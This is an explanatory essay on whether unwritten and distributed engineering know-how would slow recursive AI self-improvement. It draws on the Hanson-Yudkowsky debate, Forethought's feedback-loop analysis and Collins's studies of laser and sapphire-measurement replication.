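# Would Tacit and Distributed Engineering Knowledge Slow AI Self-Improvement?

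## The argument that unwritten know-how would slow AI self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help more. Some forecasters expect this process to speed up AI progress sharply once AI systems do most of the work of improving their software and the chips they run on. One objection is that much of what the engineers who do this work today know has never been written down, and no single person or company holds all of it. Laboratories have failed to reproduce published experiments because they lacked such know-how, and chip companies have struggled to move a working process from one factory to another. If AI systems had to acquire this know-how as slowly as people do, self-improvement might be much slower than the forecasts assume.

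### From Good's machine to the present meaning

The idea of AI self-improvement goes back to "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. History of Information, in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, traces what later writers called the singularity to this paper. Good's passage covers design but leaves out the building, testing and debugging that turn a design into a working machine, and the objection from unwritten know-how starts from that omission.

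Researchers now use the term more broadly. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI, applies it to any process in which AI assists its own research and development and the improved systems then assist it further. Humans may still take part in this process. In the report's narrowest sense, AI systems produce better code and designs for their successors, including designs for chips and manufacturing processes. AI systems can also improve by learning from tools, proofs and papers that earlier systems wrote, or by dividing work among specialised agents.

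Not every improvement made by an AI counts as self-improvement. A chatbot that thinks longer about a question may answer it better, but the model is unchanged for the next user. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, therefore distinguishes cases by whether the change lasts and whether the improved system takes part in the next round. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates systems that improve against a fixed outside test from open-ended systems that also rewrite their own standard of "better". Nearly all of the 1,250 papers it surveys belong to the first group.

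AI systems already do a good deal of AI research work. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the research directions. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but only 11.9% of proposed code changes go through with little human involvement. OpenAI reports that AI has improved chip designs by up to about 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area.

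*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic and found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that the research work itself must have become far more than twice as fast, because AI assistance does not by itself bring more chips or data, and researchers use up the easiest ideas first.

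### Three loops, and how a chip is made

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could improve itself, each with its own delay. In the software loop, AI systems find better algorithms, data and training methods for existing chips. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and smaller adjustments to a finished model take less. The second loop produces better chips, which take many months to reach data centres because a stock of them has to be manufactured first. The third loop produces more chips, which requires building new factories and takes years.

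Forethought, a research organisation, includes the manufacturing research of companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, in its second loop. For a question about know-how, it makes more sense to separate designing chips from learning to manufacture them. The chip-design loop here therefore means better designs made with existing manufacturing processes, and the chip-production loop means more chips, or chips made by better processes.

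All of these sources of progress have been contributing at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year, while computing per dollar grows about 1.5-fold and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold. How strong the objection is depends on whether the software loop could keep accelerating without the other two. Forethought reasons that a loop accelerates if doubling research effort more than doubles the resulting output, because each further doubling then arrives sooner than the last. It roughly estimates that the software loop has about a 50% chance of meeting this condition, compared with 65% for its chip-technology loop and 80% for chip production, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation. If software falls short, further acceleration has to come through chips, and what people know inside chip factories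 becomes much more important.

A chip factory, called a fab, builds many chips side by side on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It builds them layer by layer. Machines deposit a film of material, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, print a pattern on it with light, etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, and clean the surface for the next layer. The process recipe lists these steps in order, with the machine settings for each. For an advanced chip, it has thousands of steps and takes months. The finest patterns need EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells commercially. Yield is the share of finished chips that work. Engineers raise it through learning cycles, in which they make a batch, measure it, change something and try again. A small change at one step can cause a defect hundreds of steps later, so finding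 the cause can be slow even for people who know the production line well.

### The objection in five premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. Sustained self-improvement needs continued engineering gains in some field. The field could be training methods, chip design or manufacturing, but somewhere the gains have to keep coming.

2. Much of the know-how behind those gains is tacit and distributed. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not written down, or cannot write down, well enough for someone else to act on it. (Explicit knowledge, by contrast, travels in words, numbers, drawings or code without personal contact.) Distributed knowledge is know-how divided among many people, teams, machines and suppliers, so that no single one of them holds it all. A fab could have either problem without the other: one veteran might carry an unwritten trick, or fifty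 suppliers might each keep a perfectly clear manual that nobody has read alongside the other forty-nine.

3. Such know-how moves slowly, and people rebuild it slowly where they lack it. Newcomers have to work beside those who already have the skill, or repeat much of the trial and error that produced it.

4. AI systems would face the same slowness. This does not follow from the third premise, which concerns people. An AI system can read far more than an engineer can, and a company can copy it once it has learned something. The premise is that these advantages would not remove the need for slow contact with experts, machines and materials.

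5. No other route makes up the delay. Software gains might stand in for better chips, for instance. Or the firms that already hold the know-how might put AI systems to work inside their own plants, in which case much of it would not have to move at all.

The argument requires all five premises to hold for the same loop. Evidence that a chip process is hard to transfer supports the third premise for chip production, but not for the software loop, unless that loop soon runs out of gains on the chips it has.

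### What "throttle" could mean

Throttling self-improvement means making it markedly slower than it would otherwise be, without necessarily stopping it. This could be a one-off delay, a lasting lower rate of progress, or a ceiling. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the first round of improvement takes twelve months and each later round takes three quarters as long as the one before. Three rounds then take about 28 months, and ten take about 45.

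Now suppose AI systems lose a year at the start while they learn some craft, but lose no more time to it after that. Every later milestone slips by twelve months, so the third round ends at month 40 and the tenth at month 57, but the explosion is just as fast once it begins.

If missing know-how instead makes every round 50% longer, the third round ends at about month 42, and someone watching up to that point could hardly tell this case from the one-off delay. The tenth round ends at month 68, compared with month 57 under the one-off delay. Each round is still shorter than the last, so progress still accelerates. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) relies on the point that a handicap of the same proportion at every stage slows the whole sequence without removing the acceleration.

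By contrast, if each round needed, say, three months of physical trials that no amount of intelligence could shorten, the rounds would stop getting shorter once they reached three months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time per round as a pivotal and neglected quantity. Growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if that time falls rapidly towards zero. A minimum time per round rules this out, but it still allows growth faster than exponential, because each round might bring a larger gain than the last.

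A ceiling means that progress levels off because AI systems never acquire something they need. Genewein and colleagues point out that frictions in finite systems usually turn runaway growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows when growth would slow for automated AI research. Every technology has physical limits, so unwritten know-how would be the ceiling only if it stopped progress well short of them. That is a much stronger claim than saying it would delay progress by a year or two.

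### Who has pressed the objection, and who rejects it

The best-known precursor of the objection comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky expected a rapid, local jump in capability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", according to a summary reproduced in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson doubted that one small group could pull so far ahead of everyone else.

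Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's team, which set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. It then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without ever becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a few more key ideas would have saved it, since most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. Recent AI progress fits that description fairly well. Genewein and colleagues attribute gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many incremental changes and less to breakthroughs.

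Later that month, Hanson broadened the point in "Dreams of Autarky" (autarky means self-sufficiency), arguing that futurists tend to imagine technologies that need far less from the rest of the world than real ones do. Knowledge is spread across software, hardware and workers trained for specific tasks, and advances in each part of the economy depend on advances elsewhere.

This is the part of the second premise about distributed knowledge. Hanson's argument does not require the small insights to be unwritten, and it conflicts with the third premise. One reason in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection for doubting that a single project would dominate is that information has leaked more easily since the coming of farming and industry, so competitors copy the leader. Someone who thinks know-how hardly moves at all cannot use that argument.

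Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He said the important factors were how directly a project's output became an input to its next round and how much early wins helped with later ones. He used nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of molecules, as an example of self-sufficiency. He argued that automating one operation brings little gain while people still run the others. The large gain comes from automating the whole system, with machine parts designed so close to the level of physical law that they behave regularly and need no human workers. He granted that this would probably happen gradually. Hanson answered that even full automation need not mean local production, since different groups could each automate a speciality and trade the results.

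Recent versions of the argument put more weight on tacit knowledge. An essay from the Cosmos Institute, which draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the sociologist Harry Collins, raises the concern that a model trained on the scientific literature learns what worked without fully learning why or how. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that once AI automates the early stages of medical discovery, human work shifts to the remaining bottlenecks, where tacit knowledge and practical know-how matter. A related objection concerns missing data rather than missing skill, as in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*.

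Forethought accepts part of this argument. It expects AI to automate chip research later than software research, partly because training data is hard to get from chip specialists, who "pass their knowledge from master to apprentice" and do not work at AI laboratories. But in its 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought rejects the larger conclusion. It concedes that missing data might significantly delay the automation of AI research. Once that research is automated, it expects AI researchers to invent learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. AI systems could then learn a specialised job by shadowing whoever holds it. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the software explosion take more than twice as long. It therefore mostly rejects the fourth premise but allows for a moderate slowdown.

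Mowshowitz also sides with those who expect rapid acceleration, citing METR, which found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent progress from speeding up further. That finding concerns a software company and does not cover chip factories. The research group Epoch AI similarly separates AI research from physical technology in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). It finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would bring very fast gains, since the known bottlenecks do not clearly look strong enough to prevent them. But almost nobody has tried to work out how long a vast AI workforce would then need to develop a particular physical technology. Epoch AI could name one public attempt, a study of how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could double its solar power.

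## What makes knowledge tacit

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher. His book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, most people could pick out a friend's face among a million others but cannot say how they do it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (Thornton, 2013) points out that Polanyi's slogan leaves open what kind of "cannot" this is. People might be able to put any one part of what they know into words, just not all of it at once, or some parts might be impossible to put into words. The difference matters a lot for estimating delays, because in the first case somebody only has to do a lot of writing.

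Polanyi also held that no knowledge is wholly explicit. Kimble explains in *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* that Polanyi thought words, formulas and maps mean nothing to a reader who lacks the unspoken understanding needed to interpret them. That may well be true, but it applies to every engineering document, including the ones that strangers follow every day without trouble, so it cannot explain why some processes are hard to copy and others easy.

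The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades watching physicists try to reproduce each other's work, used a narrower definition. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) defines tacit knowledge as whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulas, diagrams or verbal instructions. This definition can be tested to some extent. If a team fails using another laboratory's papers but succeeds after a week's visit there, the visit probably supplied something the papers lacked.

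### Five things a visit can pass on

Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that people pass on this way. The first is *concealed knowledge*, which experts leave out of a paper because they don't want to reveal a trick of the trade or because the journal has no room for it. A company might publish a paper on a new etching process but omit the gas mixture that makes it work, which a visitor could read off the machine.

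*Mismatched salience* occurs when the expert and the learner pay attention to different variables among the many that might matter in a new process, so the expert unintentionally leaves out something that the learner does not know to ask about. Gourlay's *'Tacit knowledge'*, a review of how researchers use the term, describes a fitting industrial case in which workers who unloaded butane knew that it leaked but did not know that the leaks mattered until they had safety training.

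*Ostensive knowledge* is knowledge that an expert can convey only by pointing, demonstrating or letting someone feel the thing. For example, physicists who hang a crystal from a tungsten wire have to polish the wire to just the right degree, which they can't describe in words.

*Unrecognized knowledge* is passed on when a visitor picks up an expert's habit and neither realises that it is important. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000), an earlier version of the same article, gives the example of Stradivari's violin varnish. Apprentices learned to use it, and researchers worked out only centuries later that its properties were important.

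The last kind is *uncognized or uncognizable knowledge*. People speak their native language in well-formed sentences without knowing how, and they learn to do so by unconscious imitation. The economist Michael Piore describes an engineering parallel in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*. The programmers on a large software project each write a separate piece, but they somehow come to share a picture of the whole architecture, much of it without words. The name has two parts because people disagree about the nature of such abilities. Some expect science to explain them all eventually in terms of brains and bodies, while others think that abilities like language are irreducibly social. Collins saw no need to settle this in order to study laboratories, because as long as science keeps advancing, some new experiment will always be at the stage where people can pass on part of the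 skill only in person.

### Tacit by circumstance and tacit in principle

The five kinds overlap a good deal, and Collins later concluded that this earlier work had grouped together things that are tacit for different reasons. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) reclassifies them by the obstacle to writing them down.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is tacit because of how people happen to deal with one another. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason": somebody is keeping a secret, or nobody thinks to mention it. Gourlay tells of a foreman who knew that the dust in a factory was over the legal limit when the hands of a clock across the floor were no longer visible. The foreman could have written that down in one sentence. People can make relational knowledge explicit a piece at a time, though they may not find out which piece a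 newcomer needs until the newcomer is in trouble.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is tacit because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, and Polanyi in fact supplied a formula for it. A rider who is tipping over at an angle α while travelling at speed v should steer towards that side along a curve whose radius r follows

r ∝ v² / α.

Doubling the speed at the same tilt calls for a curve with four times the radius, and doubling the tilt at the same speed should halve the radius. No person can calculate this while riding. Collins has pointed out that a robot with faster reactions might, so the knowledge stays tacit in people mostly because they are too slow to use the explicit version.

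*Collective* tacit knowledge depends on judgements that people absorb by belonging to a society or group, and that shift with the context. Collins argues that a machine can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Henry, in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, notes that a written procedure for diagnosing a rash applies only after someone has decided the rash is worth a doctor's time, and that this threshold varies between cultures. Chipmaking probably involves less of this kind of knowledge than baking does, since a finished chip either passes its electrical tests or fails them. But deciding which odd reading on a production line deserves a week of an engineer's attention may be closer to the baker's problem.

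Relational and somatic knowledge are tacit only by circumstance, because someone could write them down with enough effort or better science. Collective knowledge is supposed to be tacit in principle, but accounts differ on whether it is. Henry takes Collins to have shown that nobody could ever make it fully explicit, even with massive supercomputers or armies of researchers. Collins is more cautious, writing that nobody can do it "as far as we can foresee", because small steps from present knowledge will not get there, though some genius might explain the social tomorrow. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) rejects the category, arguing that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn from interacting with each other, which does not require any knowledge that belongs to the group itself. Knowledge that nobody can write down may still be learnable by taking part, as when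 children learn to talk, but this does not settle whether a machine could learn it that way.

Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, asks anyone who calls knowledge tacit to specify for whom and when. A process recipe that is clear to an engineer with ten years in the plant may be useless to a new graduate. Experts can also be better at explaining their knowledge than they appear. Gourlay notes that doctors who diagnose at a glance often learned the underlying biology from textbooks and can recall it when the quick judgement fails.

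The economist Robin Cowan and colleagues, whose work Kimble discusses, suspect that this has caused errors in many studies. A research group may know its manuals so well that nobody opens them any more. An observer sees no manual in use and concludes that the knowledge is tacit, even though it is written down. Cowan and colleagues add that people often leave things unwritten because of the work involved. They have to agree on terms, write the material up and keep revising it, which is hardest in a new field where the terms keep changing.

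### How a difficult procedure becomes routine

Collins describes four ways a procedure that once needed a master becomes ordinary. The simplest is for people to work together, so that secrets come out, wrong guesses about what matters get corrected, and the expert can point at things. Better science may also reveal why a habit works, so that a stranger can learn it from a document. A skill can also spread from person to person while staying tacit, so that more and more people can do something none of them can explain. Finally, somebody can build the skill into a "turnkey" device that a buyer only has to switch on.

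The four routes differ in how much they depend on people meeting. An explanation or a turnkey machine can be sent anywhere as quickly as the mail, whereas a skill that stays tacit needs contact each time it moves to someone new. Thornton objects that a machine which does a typist's job somewhere else does not make the typist's own knowledge any less tacit. This seems right about knowledge, but it makes little difference to delay, since whoever buys the machine no longer needs the typist.

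Buying a turnkey machine can remove the need for one body of tacit knowledge, but it can also lead workers to develop another. When Piore first studied how factories install new equipment, he found that the engineers who designed a machine, or the vendor's staff, came with it and became its first operators. The expectation had been that each machine would arrive with a blueprint for installing and running it. These first operators got the machine working alongside the plant's maintenance crew, then gradually handed it over to workers with less formal training. Those workers came to understand the machine in their own way, had great trouble putting this understanding into words, and often altered the equipment to make it easier to run.

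### Four obstacles that are easily mistaken for it

Missing know-how is only one possible reason someone fails to copy a process. Four other reasons are common, and each can be checked with a fairly simple test.

**Secrecy.** An obstacle is due to secrecy if it would disappear once the experts wrote down, fully and honestly, everything they know that seems relevant to them. Collins counts secrets as tacit knowledge because a newcomer experiences them in the same way. For estimating delays, it is better to treat secrets separately, because a leak or a licence can release a secret overnight but cannot release a skill. Mismatched salience still counts as tacit, because the experts' honest document would leave out the crucial point, not realising that anybody needed it.

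To check for **missing equipment or materials**, an expert can try the job with the newcomer's machines and supplies. If the expert fails there but succeeds again back home, the equipment or materials are probably the cause. For years, physicists elsewhere could not tell whether a Moscow team's measurements on sapphire depended on better technique or better crystals. When an American-grown crystal gave a similar result, technique became the better explanation.

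**Facts that nobody has discovered.** If nobody anywhere can do the thing reliably, a newcomer has no expert to learn from and must do research like everybody else. When a plant cannot yet make a chip that no other plant has made, the facts it needs may still be undiscovered.

**Physical waiting time** is the time the best available practitioner takes to do a job with everything to hand, at least until somebody finds a better method. The Glasgow physicists trying to repeat the Moscow measurements pumped air out of a chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. A visitor from Moscow halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs and saving the best vacuum for the final measurement, which showed that half of the original wait was not physically necessary.

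### A setting that nobody knows about

The tests are harder to apply when something matters but nobody knows it does. Suppose two chip plants own the same model of cleaning machine, but a valve is slightly less open at the first plant than at the second. The process recipe does not mention the valve. Yield is good at the first plant and poor at the second, and nobody at either plant suspects that the valve is the reason.

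Even if the first plant's engineers wrote down everything they know, they would leave out the valve, so the omission isn't due to secrecy. A complete file of every position and setting on the machine would still solve the problem, even if nobody who compiled or read it understood why, because exhaustive copying can sometimes substitute for understanding.

Suppose the first plant's engineers visit the second. If they adjust the valve by habit whenever they start up a machine, yield recovers on the second plant's own equipment, because that habit was what the plant lacked. But if an installer set the valve years ago and nobody has touched it since, the visiting engineers fail too. Shipping the first plant's machine over would work, but the problem isn't simply one of equipment, because a new machine of the same model would not help.

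The fact is only partly undiscovered. Nobody has discovered that the valve matters, but the first plant makes good chips reliably, so the process is already achievable with current practice.

As for waiting, suppose (with invented numbers) that each batch takes two months and the second plant's engineers test twelve possible causes one at a time, reaching the valve last. That takes two years. If someone had told them the answer, they would have needed only one batch to confirm it, so two months of the delay are physical and twenty-two come from not knowing. They could also have tested all twelve causes at once in two months, using more wafers and machine time. The delay from not knowing therefore depends partly on how many experiments a plant has the resources to run at once.

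Whether this is tacit knowledge therefore depends on what keeps the valve in position. If the engineers keep it there by habit, and new staff pick up the habit, it is reasonable to call this tacit knowledge, and visitors will pick it up too. If the valve is there by luck, the first plant's machine works because of a fact nobody has discovered, and the remedy is to experiment or to copy every setting.

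### Whether the term covers too much

Collins found a real case of this kind when he studied laser builders. The lead from a large capacitor to the laser's top electrode had to be short. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that people who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. People who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. At first, even the successful builders did not necessarily know that the length mattered. Collins called this tacit knowledge. Gourlay replies that the builders were simply ignorant of what had made their lasers work, and that calling ignorance knowledge stretches the meaning of the word. Thornton similarly objects that the builders got short leads by copying and were not responding to the leads' length.

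This is part of a wider criticism that researchers apply the term to every failure to copy. Gourlay counts six uses of it for individuals alone, from skills that people cannot explain to things they could easily have said if anyone had asked. Cowan and colleagues call the notion "unproductively amorphous". Perraton and Tarrant (2007), in *What does tacit knowledge actually explain?*, complain that economists treat it as an established fact when it is a hypothesis that needs testing. Foss (2007), in *More on Tacit Knowledge*, reports their further point that the term often just redescribes whatever it was supposed to explain. That could easily happen with a case Piore discusses, the Horndal iron works in Sweden, where productivity rose by about 2% a year for fifteen years with no new capital investment. The workers presumably learned something, but calling it tacit knowledge explains nothing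 further until somebody identifies what they learned and why no manual contained it.

Collins replies that knowing something is, at bottom, being able to do it. People who can ride a bicycle know how to ride it, whether or not they know how they manage it. This answers the philosophical worry well enough for bicycles, where riders constantly correct themselves, but less well for a lead that happened to be short. Gourlay would reserve the term "tacit" for cases where people's behaviour clearly depended on knowledge they were unaware of. That definition is tidier but too narrow for a question about delay, because it would exclude the foreman and the clock, and a newcomer can lose months for lack of a remark like that.

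The better defence of the term is that it leads to a prediction. If tacit knowledge is the obstacle, personal contact should succeed where documents have failed, and more documents of the same sort should not help much. A successful visit is still imperfect evidence, because visitors may also see secrets, borrow materials or become convinced that the thing can be done. One physicist told Collins that staff in the laboratory regularly built helium–neon lasers, which take great patience to line up, and that nobody would ever believe such a laser could work unless they already knew it.

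## Copying a laser and a sapphire measurement

Collins described two cases in which physicists failed badly when they had only written instructions, then succeeded after working with someone who already had the skill. One involved a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, and the other a measurement on sapphire crystals in the late 1990s. But the difficulty eased fairly quickly once the right people met, and some of it had little to do with knowledge that nobody could write down.

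### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

In the late 1960s, many laboratories were trying to get more power from gas lasers by raising the gas pressure. But at higher pressure, the electric current that energises the gas tends to collapse into an arc. A Canadian defence laboratory avoided this in 1968 by sending very short pulses across the tube instead of along it, so an arc had no time to form. It kept the device secret for two years and announced it in early 1970 as the TEA laser (for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure").

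The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. A more advanced version, the double discharge laser, uses a first pulse to prepare the gas for the main pulse. It could take several weeks to build because some parts were hard to machine.

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced the laser's spread from Canada to Britain. In the summer of 1971, about eighteen months after the laser was announced, Collins asked each British laboratory building one to name any others. This method, called snowball sampling, led to seven laboratories, two run by the government and five in universities. It could easily have missed an isolated group, which would have mattered because such a group is the most likely to have learned from papers. Collins therefore also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country,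 looked through applications for research grants, and searched for papers citing the original articles. These checks found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all already on the list. Collins also conducted interviews at five North American laboratories, including the inventors'.

It was easy to tell who had succeeded. As Collins later told Physics Today, a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

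Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on people who had worked in one. Collins mapped twelve main transfers of information between laboratories, and four involved someone moving for a longer period, such as on a visiting fellowship or a student placement. The successful teachers had all built a working laser themselves. Physicists described two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

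One visit was often not enough either. People went home, built something that didn't work, and then telephoned or went back. The experts couldn't give them a complete list of what mattered because they didn't have one. One physicist had four mutually contradictory theories of how the double discharge laser worked. A spokesman for the Canadian laboratory recalled that another group's success had depended on the inductance of its transformer, which is roughly how strongly it opposes a sudden change in current. People thought the inductance was insignificant at the time, and the spokesman noticed it only because of previous experience.

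The experts passed on too much about the electrodes. The source laboratory supplied equations for an ideal curved shape and gave the impression that the metal had to match it very closely. One British laboratory found the machining impossibly difficult. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both methods worked. Collins estimates that the British could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. A letter would have been enough to pass on the missing knowledge that rough electrodes are good enough.

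### Rivalry, and a near-tie with the inventors

Besides the banister rail, other evidence suggests that deliberate secrecy made the laser harder to copy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove that the authors have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and one physicist admitted to always telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A visitor who didn't know what to ask could therefore leave without a crucial detail.

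Collins found no military or commercial reason for this secrecy in Britain. The universities were competing with each other, and small groups worried that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. Of the 21 pairs among the seven laboratories, eight had not heard of each other's work on the laser. When Collins told them about each other, none got in touch.

The study therefore shows that papers as physicists wrote them around 1970 were not enough, but not that the best paper they could have written would also have failed. Somebody eventually published an unusually thorough article, with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making the cutting tool. An American university group set out to build a laser from it, and first telephoned its authors to check that the tolerances were correct. Collins didn't yet know the outcome when he wrote.

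Collins says in a footnote that the British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a double discharge laser, although the simpler design seems not to have occurred to them. He uses this to support his concession that someone could reinvent the laser without reading about it at all. The British laboratory also appears among those that learned from contact with others, so its work isn't a clean case of independent invention. But if two capable groups were already that close, the Canadians' unwritten knowledge can't have saved either of them much more than six months, at least on the double discharge version.

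The wider timetable is only weak evidence against the view that know-how holds up progress for years. Within eighteen months of the announcement, seven British laboratories had built the laser or were working on it. Canadian firms began selling it soon afterwards, and a British laboratory whose own attempt had failed bought one.

The load on the teachers may be a more lasting problem, because when only a few people have a skill, teaching it takes time away from improving it. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement to give talks and attend conferences, and reported that this stopped development work for the whole year. The British defence laboratory, which taught most of the others, became harder to reach as it received more enquiries.

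### Measuring how long a crystal rings

The sapphire measurement came out of the search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. Physicists look for them by bouncing laser light between hanging mirrors. The mirrors also vibrate slightly, which can drown out the signal. If a mirror is made from a material that rings for a long time at a very pure tone, most of its vibration stays close to that tone, away from the frequencies where a wave might show up.

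The quality factor, or Q, measures how well something rings. It compares the energy stored in a vibrating object with the energy it loses in each cycle:

Q = 2π × (energy stored) / (energy lost per cycle).

For an object vibrating at frequency f, the size of the vibration falls to about 37% of its starting value in a time

τ = Q / (πf).

The crystals in these experiments vibrated about 40,000 times a second. A Q of 5 × 10⁷ gives a τ of just under seven minutes, and a Q of 4 × 10⁸ gives about 53 minutes. (Collins writes that the ringing can last for tens of years, apparently from reading Q as a number of seconds.)

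To measure Q, physicists hang a sapphire cylinder, usually 5 to 10 centimetres long, in a single loop of thread or wire around its middle. They pump the air out of the chamber, set the crystal vibrating with an electric field, and switch the field off. They use a laser to track how quickly the movement of one end dies away. With a good crystal, this takes about twenty minutes.

Energy also escapes through whatever is holding the crystal. In slides on the Moscow group's work, Braginsky and Mitrofanov (2002), in *Dissipation of Elastic Energy in Sapphire*, add up the losses like this:

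1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(material) + 1/Q(surface) + 1/Q(support).

The largest loss mostly determines the measured Q. Suppose the crystal and its surface would allow a Q of 4 × 10⁸, but the thread and clamp alone would limit it to 5.7 × 10⁷. The measured Q is then 5 × 10⁷, and the experimenter can't tell from that number whether the crystal or the suspension limited it. Mistakes nearly always lower the measured Q, so a high value is very hard to get by accident.

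### Twenty years apart, then three weeks together

For about twenty years, Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University had been reporting Qs of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them. According to Collins, until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth of the best Russian value. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian results. Others wondered whether the Russians had special crystals, since the early work had been for missile guidance, and the Moscow team did nothing to clear this up.

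In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. Shortly afterwards, a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty different suspensions with it, without getting a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed to explain the problem, Checkhov looked in the Moscow notebooks and found that this crystal was not as good as promised.

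The Glasgow physicists kept trying because they had watched Checkhov work and were convinced that the Russian results were real. Checkhov came back the next summer with another crystal, and the group spent 90 hours in the laboratory in a week. In mid-June 1999 they measured a Q of over 10⁸, the first in the West, and soon got a similar result with an American-grown crystal. An earlier version of Collins's article reports that by September a member of the Glasgow group had repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. This person had been present during Checkhov's visits, so the skill reached a third laboratory through someone who had learned it by watching.

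The Glasgow group's leader said the most important lesson was patience. The group used to try for a morning, get the same Q several times and accept it. Checkhov would go on for days, changing the set-up by tiny amounts, before believing such a result. He also wasted less effort on each try by using a very short suspension, which made the thread less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. The Glasgow group had been using steel piano wire for the suspension, and Checkhov brought fine Chinese silk.

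The thread also had to be greasy. Checkhov would run it across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear, and the Glasgow physicists found by trial and error that only some of them had suitable skin. They recorded in their notebooks whose grease they had used on each run. Lard also worked, but they had to judge the amount by eye. One run that Collins watched gave a lower result than expected, and the experimenter attributed this to the band of grease on the crystal, which had looked a little thin.

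Much of this was already in print. A 1985 book in English by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also included a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but Collins points out that readers could easily have taken this for a rough sketch that was not to scale. So the visits mainly showed which of the many published and unpublished details deserved days of work, rather than revealing secret ingredients.

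Collins suggests an easy way to record some of this tacit knowledge. Authors could report how long their first success took, how many attempts they made, and how many attempts a new sample still takes. A reader who knows that the experts needed 150 tries will know not to give up after 20. Most journals leave these figures out, and authors may feel that reporting them makes their work look weak.

### From black magic to a line in a report

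One physicist told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a lot of "black magic". The method became ordinary practice soon afterwards. In July 1999, a month after the Glasgow success, an Australian group said in a brief report that it had independently confirmed the Moscow results, using tungsten wire.

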